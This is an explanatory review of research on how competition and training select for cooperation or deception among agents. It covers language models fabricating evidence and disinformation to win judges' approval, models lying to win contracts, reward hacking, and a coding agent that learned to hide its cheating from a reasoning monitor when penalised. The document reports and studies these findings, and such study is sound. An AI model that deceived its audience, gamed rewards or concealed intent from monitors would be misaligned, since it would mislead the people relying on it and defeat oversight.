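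Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give formulas for such strategies and for a generous counterpart. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the formulas allow this pair:

| What happened in the previous round | Extortioner cooperates | Generous player cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 80% | 100% |
| It cooperated, the other defected | 30% | 50% |
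| It defected, the other cooperated | 50% | 70% |
| Both defected | 0% | 20% |

Payoffs here are gains over mutual defection, so mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player. The extortioner's partner always gains half as much as the extortioner. A partner that learns to maximise its own payoff ends up cooperating every time, which gives it 1.14 per round and the extortioner 2.29.

The generous player accepts the opposite bargain. Whenever the pair falls short of mutual cooperation, its partner loses only half as much as it does. It can therefore never beat anyone. The long-run gains per round are:

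| Gain to | against an extortioner | against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| an extortioner | 0 | 1.33 |
| a generous player | 0.67 | 2 |

When an extortioner meets a generous player, the extortioner earns twice as much. But against either type of opponent, a generous player earns more than an extortioner would, because two extortioners end up defecting against each other while two generous players cooperate fully. In a population of two, the extortioner earns more. With three agents the strategies tie, and with four or more the generous strategy earns more on average and spreads. The main effect of population size here is that outearning an opponent is a greater advantage when there are fewer agents.

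Stewart and Plotkin found the same pattern in simulated populations of 100 players that copied successful strategies. Populations that started with extortion evolved towards generosity. When players could use any strategy based on only the previous round, populations spent more than 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as expected by chance. These strategies are a tiny part of the range of possibilities, so populations may still have spent most of their time elsewhere.

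*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) reports that extortion does better when the two sides come from separate populations, like a host species and the microbes that live inside it. The table shows a reason for this, which is that extortioners in one population never have to face each other. Within a single population, the paper finds that extortion can't be the end point of evolution but can help cooperation get started.

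*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) found a similar role for extortion among learning agents. It trained agents against a varied pool of simple co-players. To do well against all of them, an agent had to work out during play which co-player it was facing and adapt without any change to its parameters. This adaptability made it exploitable, and a new agent trained only against a frozen copy of it learned to extort it. When two such extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Fixed extortioners can't do this, because neither changes its strategy under pressure. Agents trained in a mixed pool of simple co-players and other learners also came to cooperate, without these steps being staged separately.

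### Societies of language models

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) uses a donation game to test the role of reputation. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds in pairs. One agent in each pair decides how much to give, and the other receives double that amount. No agent meets the same partner twice, but a donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given before, and so on for up to three rounds. All the agents in a run used the same model, with five runs per model.

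Cooperation among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents rose over ten generations in three of the five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. This small initial difference may have decided the outcome, though five runs are too few to establish a threshold. GPT-4o agents became less generous in all five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little on average, though in several runs cooperation rose and then collapsed.

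Reputation seems to have contributed to the rise in cooperation. When agents could see only one step of the chain instead of three, cooperation among Claude agents rose less and Gemini's gains disappeared. In six generations of the best Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out, compared with two generations of the best GPT-4o run. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. This fits the mutation bias that Pilgrim and colleagues warned about.

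Vallinder and Hughes also let donors spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents did so in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude agents ended up richer on average, but they punished in only 0.06% of encounters, a total of about four times across five runs. So few punishments are unlikely to have made much direct difference. The prompt's warning that others might punish could have encouraged generosity, or the increase could be due to chance.

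#### Five hundred users who copy success

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied newer models and larger populations in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, using prompts that called for either a selfish or a collective attitude. Each model then turned its strategies into code. The games involved contributing to a public good, reaching a threshold of contributions to avert a disaster, and harvesting a shared resource that can run out.

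The simulation gave 512 users an assistant each. In every generation, each user compared results with one other user, chosen at random, and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

1/(1 + exp[−β(π₂ − π₁)])

where π₁ is the user's own payoff and π₂ the other's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant β sets the strength of selection. At the largest possible difference in payoff, a user copies a more successful one 56% of the time if β is 0.25, 73% if it is 1, and 98% if it is 4. Occasional random changes kept all the options available.

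After 2,000 generations, the results depended heavily on how many assistants played in each game. In each cell below, the first number is the share of users with a collective prompt, and the second is total welfare, from 0% (the worst possible result) to 100% (the best).

| Players per game | β | Public good | Averting disaster | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 53%, 71% | 26%, 67% | 61%, 83% |
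| 4 | 1 | 40%, 65% | 18%, 57% | 56%, 91% |
| 4 | 4 | 18%, 49% | 24%, 56% | 12%, 94% |
| 64 | 0.25 | 23%, 19% | 24%, 26% | 36%, 24% |
| 64 | 1 | 11%, 4% | 9%, 23% | 19%, 15% |
| 64 | 4 | 4%, 1% | 3%, 24% | 6%, 8% |

The total population was 512 throughout, so the table shows the effect of group size, not population size. Larger groups did worse in every comparison. Willis and colleagues attribute this to selection between groups. If half the users have collective prompts, about one in 16 random groups of four consists entirely of those users, while a group of 64 almost never does. Another possible reason is that the strategies respond to how many others cooperated. In a group of four, one agent's choice is a third of what each partner sees, but in a group of 64 it is barely noticeable. The researchers expected selection between groups to weaken if each user played more games per generation,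 because lucky groupings would average out. Raising the number of games from 4 to 16 changed very little, which fits the explanation based on responsive strategies at least as well as the one based on selection between groups.

Stronger selection usually reduced the share of collective prompts, but did not always reduce welfare. In the shared-resource game with four players, the strongest selection left 12% of users with a collective prompt and produced the highest welfare in the table. Gemini's selfish strategies had taken over 87% of the population, but they harvested with restraint in small groups, so the low share of collective prompts did not mean that cooperation had collapsed.

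The base model therefore affects how "selfish" strategies behave in practice. In the public-goods game, groups made up entirely of Gemini's selfish strategies still achieved good welfare, while groups made up of GPT's came close to the worst possible result. But in groups of 64, at medium selection strength, GPT's selfish strategies reached 65% of the population and Gemini's reached 16%. As in the worked example with two groups, restraint helped the group as a whole but became less common within it.

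The experimenters wrote both attitudes into the prompts, so only the spread of selfishness is emergent here. The simulation also left out communication and reputation, which Willis and colleagues suggest adding where many assistants interact. *CoopEval* (2026) compared such remedies in mixed groups of language models. One version of a reputation system raised welfare only from 7% to 23% of the way to the best outcome, while contracts between agents reached 80%. But contracts were the only remedy that failed to get GPT-4o and Qwen-30B to cooperate in a stag hunt.

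## Deception when winning depends on a judge's approval

In a market or an election, an agent's payoff depends on a judge, such as a customer or voter, who hears competing claims and picks a winner. If the judge can't check the claims, an agent can win by making its offer sound better than it is. In a donation game or a shared orchard, by contrast, the payoff follows directly from what the players do.

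### When a false claim pays

Let *g* be what an agent gains from an undetected false claim, compared with what it would earn by being honest. With probability *d* the judge catches the claim, and the agent then ends up *L* worse off than if it had been honest. False claims earn more on average if

(1 − *d*)*g* > *dL*

which is the same as *d* < *g*/(*g* + *L*).

Suppose two firms bid for a contract worth 100. An honest bid wins 40% of the time, so it earns 40 on average. An undetected lie raises the chance of winning to 60%, so *g* is 20. A firm caught lying loses the contract and pays a fine of 50, which is 90 worse than the honest average, so *L* is 90. Lying pays if the client catches less than 20/110, or about 18%, of lies. If the client catches one lie in ten, a lying firm earns 49 on average. If the client catches one in four, it earns 32.5, less than it would by being honest.

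A heavier fine can make up for poor detection, as long as some lies are caught. If one lie in ten is caught, the fine would have to exceed 140 to deter lying, which is more than the contract is worth.

If training rewards a judge's approval and messages with false claims win more often, false claims will become more common, whether or not the agent intends to deceive anyone. But false claims don't always have an advantage, because an honest message may be just as convincing.

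### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences. The title is their name for competitive success at the cost of alignment, which means how well an AI system's behaviour fits what people want from it. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in three settings:

- Sales: the model wrote a pitch for an electronics product from its Amazon description.
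- Elections: it wrote a short campaign speech from a real candidate's biography.
- Social media: it wrote a post about a news article.

Each setting had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o-mini played all 20 characters in the audience. The model wrote two messages about each item, and every character commented on both and chose one. The characters had no source to check the messages against, and the training did not penalise invented details.

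The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, kept whichever of two messages most characters preferred and trained the model to produce more like it. The second, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each character thought of the two messages. Both messages came from the same model, so selection acted on one model's answers rather than on a population of agents.

El and Zou then compared the trained models' messages with those of the untrained versions, and used GPT-4o to check them for misconduct. They report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% increase in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

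#### What the percentages measure

The gains are percentage points above a tie, so a 6.3% rise in sales means that the trained model's pitch won about 56.3% of comparisons. The increases in misconduct are relative to the starting rate, which was low:

| Reported increase | Share of messages before | Share after | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive marketing, +14.0% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 0.32 |
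| Election disinformation, +22.3% | 5.70% | 6.97% | 1.27 |
| Social media disinformation, +188.6% | 1.66% | 4.79% | 3.13 |

The rise in deceptive marketing is only about three more pitches per thousand, and it may be noise. The rates are averages over three runs of GPT-4o's check, and two of those runs gave 2.54% both before and after training. The rise on social media is much more reliable, because all three runs gave nearly the same result.

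The pairs of figures also mix different models and methods. Llama gained 6.3 points in sales after rejection fine-tuning, which increased deceptive marketing by 5.7%. The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing comes from Llama after text feedback. The election pair combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Only the social media pair comes from a single trained model.

"Disinformation" is a broad label here because GPT-4o checked for any number or quantitative claim missing from the source, so a true figure that the writing model drew from its general knowledge would count. One post that did distort its source put the death toll of a bombing at 80, when the figure in the article was at least 78.

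#### Did the false claims win the audience?

The results only partly fit the idea that false claims won approval, because these claims didn't consistently rise most where the models gained most. Llama gained engagement on social media after text feedback, while its rate of disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Qwen's deceptive marketing rose by 57% after rejection fine-tuning, but its pitches won only 50.1% of comparisons with the untrained model's, so higher sales can't explain the rise.

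The training itself might make a model more careless with facts, whatever the audience prefers. A control model trained on randomly chosen messages would have tested this, but El and Zou didn't include one. Invented details might also be a trait correlated with lively writing. Researchers could test this by showing an audience the same message with and without the invented detail.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Deceptive marketing and populist language again rose on average, but election disinformation didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The choice of judges therefore affects what a model learns to say.

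The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. In 925 choices between pairs of product pitches, human participants preferred the trained Llama's version 56.2% of the time. That test didn't measure whether the pitches misled them.

#### Instructions to be truthful

Every prompt told the model to stay true to its source. The influencer's prompt, for example, asked for a post that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts". Training still increased most kinds of misconduct. The instruction may have kept rates low in both the trained and untrained models, since both received it, but El and Zou did not test prompts without it.

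*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) reports that, in many cases, prompting models to be truthful left listeners with less accurate beliefs than the default prompts did.

### Invented evidence in court

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test of what approval rewards do. They trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in 1,121 historical cases from London's Old Bailey court. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easier to identify. Another language model played the juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor earned reward for raising that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

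The smaller prosecutor raised a sceptical juror's initial probability of 10% by 49 points before training and by 86 points after it. The number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. A judge who is hard to convince does not necessarily check facts. After training with the sceptical juror, nearly every case contained invented evidence, compared with 73% after training with a neutral one.

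Wei and colleagues also analysed 8,800 transcripts to see which of 42 strategies were associated with higher final probabilities, after adjusting for the strength of the case and the type of prompt. False information and misrepresentation had some of the strongest associations, but so did honest methods such as logical argument, and the reward didn't distinguish between them.

The models made up some claims unintentionally. When the researchers asked whether specific invented claims were true, models from later in training accepted more of them.

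### The Bidding Arena

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Evolving Deception* that when agents improve themselves under competition, deception emerges as an "evolutionarily stable strategy".

In their Bidding Arena, two agents compete for a client's contract in 50 scenarios. In one scenario, the client has $5,000 and needs a website in 14 days. One bidder can meet the budget but needs 21 days. The other can meet the deadline but charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants. GPT-4o plays the client, who sees only what the bidders say. It also plays an auditor, who compares their statements with the facts but doesn't influence the result.

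Ying and colleagues tested six models. An agent took part in a bidding session, reflected on the outcome and rewrote its own instructions. The table shows the results when the prompts neither allowed nor forbade lying:

| Model | Sessions with a false claim, before and after | Contracts won, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 88%, 94% | 8%, 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 84%, 92% | 4%, 20% |
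| Kimi K2 | 88%, 92% | 2%, 32% |
| GPT-5 | 94%, 98% | 6%, 48% |
| Grok-4 | 86%, 90% | 10%, 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90%, 96% | 4%, 36% |

Deception can't have emerged through this process, because at least 84% of sessions contained a false claim before any agent had revised anything. Lying became only slightly more common while wins increased several times over, so the agents probably improved in other ways too, perhaps by making promises that suited the client better.

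The starting win rates are also puzzling. They match the rates in contests where each bidder made a single proposal, and in those no model won more than 12% of contracts from either side. But the client was told to name one of the two bidders as the winner, so bidders should have won half the time on average. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain.

#### Is deception evolutionarily stable here?

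Deception is evolutionarily stable if a few honest newcomers can't spread in a population of deceivers. The Bidding Arena has no such population. It has two bidders, one of which revised its instructions once. The experiment never replaced an agent with a copy of a more successful one, and it had no group of honest bidders to introduce as newcomers.

A smaller experiment, with three models and ten scenarios, came closest to comparing deceptive bidders with honest ones. Its prompts allowed lying. Some agents revised their instructions freely, others were guided to deceive, and others were guided to win without lying. Gemini won every contract when guided not to lie. But Gemini and Kimi still made more than five false claims per session under that guidance, compared with about 3.7 for agents that revised freely, so the experiment can't show how honest bidders would fare.

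Deceptive strategies transferred better to new scenarios. Ying and colleagues tested revised agents in nine unfamiliar scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won every contract after being guided to deceive, while Qwen won 67% after being guided to be honest. One likely reason is that a bidder can promise any client to meet every requirement, even though its real strengths suit only some clients.

Using GPT-4o as both client and auditor could have introduced a shared bias, but this seems a minor problem. Human experts who reviewed 50 sessions agreed with the client's choice 96% of the time and largely agreed with the auditor about which statements were deceptive. The client's instructions matter more. Their first criterion was whether a bidder had "explicitly" promised to meet the requirements, and the client couldn't check whether the promise was true. The experts used the same criteria, so their agreement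 doesn't show that real clients would be as easy to fool. A real client could ask for references or withhold payment if the website was late.

### Vague answers in Among Us

False claims are riskier when the judges have seen some of the facts. In the game Among Us, most players are crewmates who complete tasks, while a few secret impostors try to kill them. Players meet to discuss suspicions and vote on whom to eject. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games with four to eight players, all running on Llama 3.2.

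Another model, Gemini, classified the deceptive statements. Equivocation, meaning vague or non-committal answers, made up 91.2% of them, outright falsehoods 2.2%, and concealment 0.7%. The rest were unclassifiable. Impostors won most games, but none of the three types of deception predicted who would win. The number of impostors mattered much more.

Games with more ejections also had more equivocation, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. Longer games could produce the same pattern, because they contain more statements of every kind.

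Vagueness makes sense for a player who would be ejected if caught in a lie, because a vague answer is hard to disprove. It also gives the others little reason to change their vote. But this experiment couldn't have selected for vagueness, since the agents weren't trained on the results and no agents were copied. The preference may come from Llama's earlier training, which could have discouraged plain falsehoods more than evasive answers. The study is evidence about how one model behaves when it has a reason to deceive, but it can't show what repeated competition would produce.

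### Robots that hid their food

Language models could pick up deception from the lies and sales talk in human writing. *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) ruled out this source by starting with simulated robots that had small, random neural networks. The robots looked for food in an arena that also contained poison. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot could also emit blue light without penalty. Light near the food helped others find it, which created competition because only eight of the ten robots in a colony could feed at once.

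The researchers evolved 100 colonies for 500 generations under four conditions and ran each condition 20 times. The colonies consisted of either clones or unrelated robots, and the parents of the next generation came from either the best-performing individual robots or the best-performing colonies.

In three of the four conditions, the robots evolved useful signals, usually lighting up near food or poison, and did better than robots with disabled lights. In the fourth condition, unrelated robots were selected for individual performance. They tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of 20 runs other robots still approached the light. These colonies did worse than colonies with disabled lights.

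Floreano and colleagues suggest that this deception grew out of an honest cue. At first the robots flashed their blue lights at random, and because they gathered near the food, the arena was brightest there. Approaching blue light therefore helped a robot find food. Once that response had evolved, a robot could draw others away from the food by shining its light elsewhere.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, studied this condition in more detail. They measured how well the direction of the light predicted the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average peaked at 0.12 in generation 16 and then fell as robots stopped lighting up near food, but it never reached zero. As the light became less informative, other robots were less attracted to it, so lighting up near food drew less competition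 and was selected against less strongly. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time.

Most of these robots hid information rather than sending false signals. The feedback applies to both, because a misleading signal is worth less when others have learned to ignore it. In the contract example, suppose clients become wary and an undetected lie adds only 10 to the average payoff instead of 20. Lying then raises the average payoff only if clients catch fewer than 10% of lies, compared with 18% before. El and Zou's simulation had no such feedback, because GPT-4o-mini, which played the audience, never learned from being misled.

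### Which conditions decide the outcome

False claims have the greatest advantage when the honest alternative is weak, the judge can't check the facts, and liars face no later penalty. All three conditions hold in the Bidding Arena. They can also hold for a safety test that determines which AI models a company releases, if a model can pass by appearing safe. Changing only one of the conditions may not be enough to remove this advantage.

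Detection alone has mixed effects. In the repeated games run by Shi and colleagues, all the agents saw who had broken an announcement after every round. In the restaurant game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke all its announcements in the first round but only 6% in the second, and stayed below 30% after that. GPT-5.2 did not improve in this way, and in a game where someone had to volunteer to take a loss for the group, it broke its announcements more often over time. The payoffs determine which behaviour training or selection would favour, but models that receive no further training can respond to the same payoffs in opposite ways.

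Training the judge helps only partly. Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026), in *CONSCIENTIA*, simulated 150 agents navigating to destinations in New York and 100 others trying to lure them past advertising billboards, and trained both sides over ten rounds. In the navigators' best round, 70.7% of them still ended up at a billboard, although they rejected more than 90% of the suggestions to go to one. Repeated attempts can explain part of this gap, since an agent with a 10% chance of accepting each suggestion has a 72% chance of accepting at least one of twelve. The 70.7% also includes agents that reached a billboard without following a suggestion, so it overstates how many were persuaded.

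Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining penalties for misleading strategies with guidance on acceptable ones. A small number of honest examples also helped. Making the prosecutor better at recognising invented evidence did not reliably make it more honest, since a claim it knows is false can still persuade the judge. The penalties depended on an auditor's ability to identify misleading arguments, which is easier with a fixed list of evidence than with the open-ended claims that customers and voters hear.

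## How far designers can predict and steer what is selected

Wei and colleagues could penalise misleading arguments because they already knew what a misleading argument in their courtroom looked like. A designer who has to choose rewards and opponents before training starts must predict what training will select. The direction in which a known trait will move is easiest to predict. Predicting the mix of strategies a population will settle on is harder, and predicting behaviour that no agent has shown yet is harder still.

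### Which way a trait will move

If answers that show a trait earn more reward on average than answers that don't, training should make the trait more common, provided some answers show it to begin with. In the artificial problem designed by Soubki and colleagues, a trait could not become more or less common if no answer had it at the start. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in language models generally as changing how often a model uses strategies it already has, which improves its results on some tasks and suppresses strategies that other tasks need.

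Forecasting how far a trait will move also requires an assumption about how the trait's link with the reward will change during training. Several researchers have built toy models that supply one.

#### A head start can beat a higher reward

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describe a learner that keeps a score θ for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. Following the gradient of the average reward changes each score at the rate

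dθᵢ/d*t* = πᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)

where πᵢ is the current probability of action *i*, *r*ᵢ is its reward and *r̄* is the average reward. A rare action therefore gains slowly however well it pays.

One of the models has a coding agent that can do a task honestly, cheat, or fail. Honest work earns 0.8 on average, because the agent can solve only 80% of the tasks, and cheating always earns 1. Suppose failure earns nothing, and the agent starts out working honestly 10% of the time and cheating 1% of the time. The average reward is then 0.09. The score for honest work rises at a rate of 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.09) = 0.071, and the score for cheating rises at only 0.01 × (1 − 0.09) ≈ 0.009, so honest work's lead grows even though its average reward is lower.

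Honest work doesn't keep its lead. Once the agent has stopped failing and works honestly 99% of the time, the average reward is 0.802, slightly above the reward for honest work, so the score for honest work starts to fall while the score for cheating rises. In the idealised version of the model, which has no sampling noise, the action with the highest reward always dominates eventually. An agent that is honest when training is stopped early would therefore have become a cheat if training had continued long enough.

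*The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) derives the replicator equation for a very large population whose members meet at random and copy each other with a probability equal to the reward the other member received. In such a population, by contrast, the share of cheats would grow relative to the share of honest workers from the start, because the replicator equation applies directly to the shares, not to underlying scores.

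When two actions earn the same reward, the one that starts out more common increases its lead. If both start equally common, chance in the first few samples determines which one takes over, so identical runs can end with opposite traits. Larger batches and smaller learning steps reduce the differences between runs but don't eliminate them.

Geodesic also gave the learner three ways of reasoning, one of which usually failed. The other two did equally well in training, but one did badly in unfamiliar situations. Runs that started with different proportions of these two had identical reward curves but behaved differently outside training. If real models work like this, a developer can't tell from the reward curve which kind of reasoning is spreading. Geodesic presents its models as aids to intuition, not as evidence about language models.

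Some evidence from trained models also suggests that how common a behaviour is before training can determine whether training makes it more or less common. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), agents usually did best with a familiar tool, a key, but sometimes needed to switch to a hammer. When 1 in 23 decisions in the text they had learned from showed the switch, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of sampled answers learned to switch, and training closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy. When the text showed the switch less often, training strengthened the habit of using the key and left the agents performing worse than before.

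#### Varied training and reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) sets out a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model habitually reasons about how to obtain reward and acts accordingly.

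*Physics of RL*, an essay that van der Weij commented on in draft, reaches a similar prediction from a toy model. Let *p* be the probability that the model reasons about reward in some environment. Let *s* be its average reward when it does, and *l* its average reward when it relies on local skill, meaning habits that suit that environment. Its expected reward is

*J* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*l*

Reward-seeking spreads roughly as in the replicator equation, at a rate proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *l*), where *p* is how often the model uses reward-seeking, and *s* and *l* are the rewards it earns from reward-seeking and from local skill. Both rewards rise with practice, and each rises faster the more often the model uses that approach. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win because it earns more at the start and local skill improves too slowly to catch up. It can also win by earning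 the same at the start and improving faster.

Adding environments matters because skills transfer. Suppose a developer has 1,000 training steps to spend, and practice at reward-seeking in one environment counts half as much in every other one, while local skill doesn't transfer at all. The effective practice in each environment is then:

| Environments | Reward-seeking | Local skill |
|---|---|---|
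| 1 | 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps |
| 10 | 550 steps | 100 steps |
| 100 | 505 steps | 10 steps |

The essay's simulations covered up to 10,000 environments. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it took for it to dominate.

This prediction depends on strong assumptions. The model assumes that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, that both approaches can reach a perfect score, that transfers add linearly, and that getting better at one approach doesn't help with the other. Reward-seeking must also have an advantage on average at the start and transfer at least as well as local skill. The essay calls some of these assumptions unrealistic and proposes testing them on language models built to have a known advantage and a known amount of transfer.

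A commenter on the essay objected that the model leaves out the extra effort of reasoning about reward. Another objection is that varied training favours anything that transfers between tasks, including skills such as arithmetic that don't involve reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motivations that training could favour equally. The model therefore gives more reason to expect general strategies from varied training than to expect reward-seeking in particular.

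### What mix a population will settle on

A forecast for a population must account for how its strategies perform against each other. In empirical game analysis, researchers play a set of trained agents against one another, put the average results in a table, and calculate from it how selection would change a population of those agents. Policy-space response oracles use the same kind of table to choose training opponents.

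Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) introduced a widely used way of doing this in *α-Rank*, and applied it to agents for Go, soccer and poker. They consider a population of *m* agents that all use one strategy until a single agent switches to another. The newcomer either dies out or takes over before anyone else switches. If *d* is the newcomer's payoff against the established strategy minus the established strategy's payoff against the newcomer, the chance of a takeover is

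ρ = (1 − e^(−α*d*)) / (1 − e^(−*m*α*d*))

where α is the strength of selection. When *d* is zero, the chance is 1/*m*. The forecast for each strategy is the share of time the population spends using it in the long run.

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, have these measured win rates:

| Win rate of | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 80% | 40% |
| B | 20% | – | 80% |
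| C | 60% | 20% | – |

A, B and C form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With 50 agents and α = 1, a single C takes over a population of A with a probability of 18%, because 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and 1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.18. A single A takes over a population of B with a probability of 45%, and a single B is equally likely to take over a population of C. Takeovers in the other direction almost never happen. The population spends about 55% of the time with A and about 22% with each of the others, because the only agent that beats A does so narrowly.

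The Nash equilibrium of the same table is a different mix, with 43% each for A and C and 14% for B. To predict the mix, a designer therefore has to know how the population changes as well as who beats whom.

Small errors in the table can also change the forecast a lot. If A and C had played only 20 games, the standard error of C's 60% win rate would be 11 percentage points, so its true rate might easily be 49%. A would then beat both rivals, and the forecast for A would rise from 55% to 95%.

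A new strategy can overturn the forecast. Suppose a new agent, D, beats each of the others in 55% of games. The same calculation then assigns about 98% of the time to D. Better measurements of the games among A, B and C would not have revealed this, because D played in none of them.

Tables of this kind are most useful when the options are limited, as in the simulation by Willis and colleagues, where users could choose from only six combinations of model and attitude. They are least useful in an arms race, because training is meant to produce agents that aren't yet in the table.

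### Behaviour nobody has seen before

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) collected first-hand accounts of unexpected results in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one, programs competed at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, and one evolved program won by playing moves extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their representation of the board to include these moves, ran out of memory and crashed. In another, simulated creatures selected for speed grew tall and fell over instead of learning to walk.

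These stories resemble the way the hide-and-seek agents exploited the physics simulator. In each case the designers hadn't considered the behaviour beforehand, though they could have worked out afterwards why it scored well. The collection can't show how often such surprises happen, because researchers contributed the results that had surprised them.

Repeated runs give a better idea of how predictable a new behaviour is. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, evolved self-copying computer programs that earned extra processing time for performing logical operations. The most complex operation appeared in 23 of 50 populations. When the researchers rewarded only that operation, it appeared in none of 50. They could not have predicted which populations would evolve it, but rewards for the simpler operations clearly made it more likely.

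The robots misled others about food in 17 of 20 runs. The true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%, so 20 runs give only a rough forecast for another run. In the Core War experiments, programs from separate runs became more alike in how they fought but not in how their code worked. This suggests that a designer may be able to predict that agents will find some defence against a common attack, but not which one.

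### Changing what earns reward

The most direct way to steer selection is to change the payoffs, as the two payment rules did in the arithmetic market. A designer can also reward a desired trait directly.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports a large test of such steering on a single model. OpenAI added a small amount of training on realistic conversations, rewarding traits such as truthfulness, openness about reasoning and concern for people's well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks for honesty, deception, reward hacking and similar behaviour. Training on health conversations alone also reduced reward hacking and deception in other areas, and training without any health or science data improved health scores. Further harmful training was less successful at undoing the traits than it was in the ordinary model.

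This looks like trait hitchhiking in a direction the designers wanted. But the experiment involved one model that didn't compete with others. In a market that rewards deception, each of those traits would reduce the sales of any agent that had it.

Rewarding one ability can also damage another. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) studied models trained to work in several languages, including Indian ones. When answers to the same prompt were in different scripts, those in Latin script received 0.168 more reward on average, so training could shift the script even though no rule mentioned it. The researchers then added a reward from a judge whose assessment covered the behaviour they wanted to protect. Instruction-following in one Indian language improved by about five percentage points, but the model's score for extracting facts from a text in that language fell by two thirds. This was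 one run in one language, but it shows that training can fail to preserve a behaviour even when the reward covers it.

In another approach, called inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, so that taking it doesn't also mean practising disobedience. Redwood Research considers this a way to let well-behaved models earn nearly as much reward as any others.

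### Penalising an unwanted trait

If training amplifies a trait the designer doesn't want, Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty:

*r*(new) = *r*(task) − λ*s*

where *s* is the trait score and λ sets the size of the penalty. They didn't test this. The main difficulty is that *s* measures the trait through some detector, so the penalty also favours any form of the trait that the detector misses.

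Suppose an honest method earns 0.6 on average and a forbidden shortcut earns 0.9. A detector flags 90% of open shortcuts, 20% of disguised ones and, by mistake, 10% of honest answers. Average rewards then depend on the penalty for a flag:

| Method | No penalty | λ = 0.5 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Open shortcut | 0.90 | 0.45 | −2.70 |
| Disguised shortcut | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

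With the smaller penalty, open shortcuts disappear and disguised ones spread, so the problem would seem largely solved if judged by the detector's readings. The honest method does best only if the penalty λ exceeds the shortcut's advantage divided by the difference in flag rates, which is 0.3/(0.2 − 0.1) = 3. If the disguise improves until the detector flags disguised shortcuts no more often than honest answers, no penalty is large enough.

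In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language-model coding agent that sometimes cheated and said so in its written reasoning. Another model that read this reasoning caught 95% of the cheating in one test, compared with 60% for a model that saw only the agent's actions. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the agent eventually learned to cheat without revealing it, so they could no longer rely on its reasoning to detect cheating.

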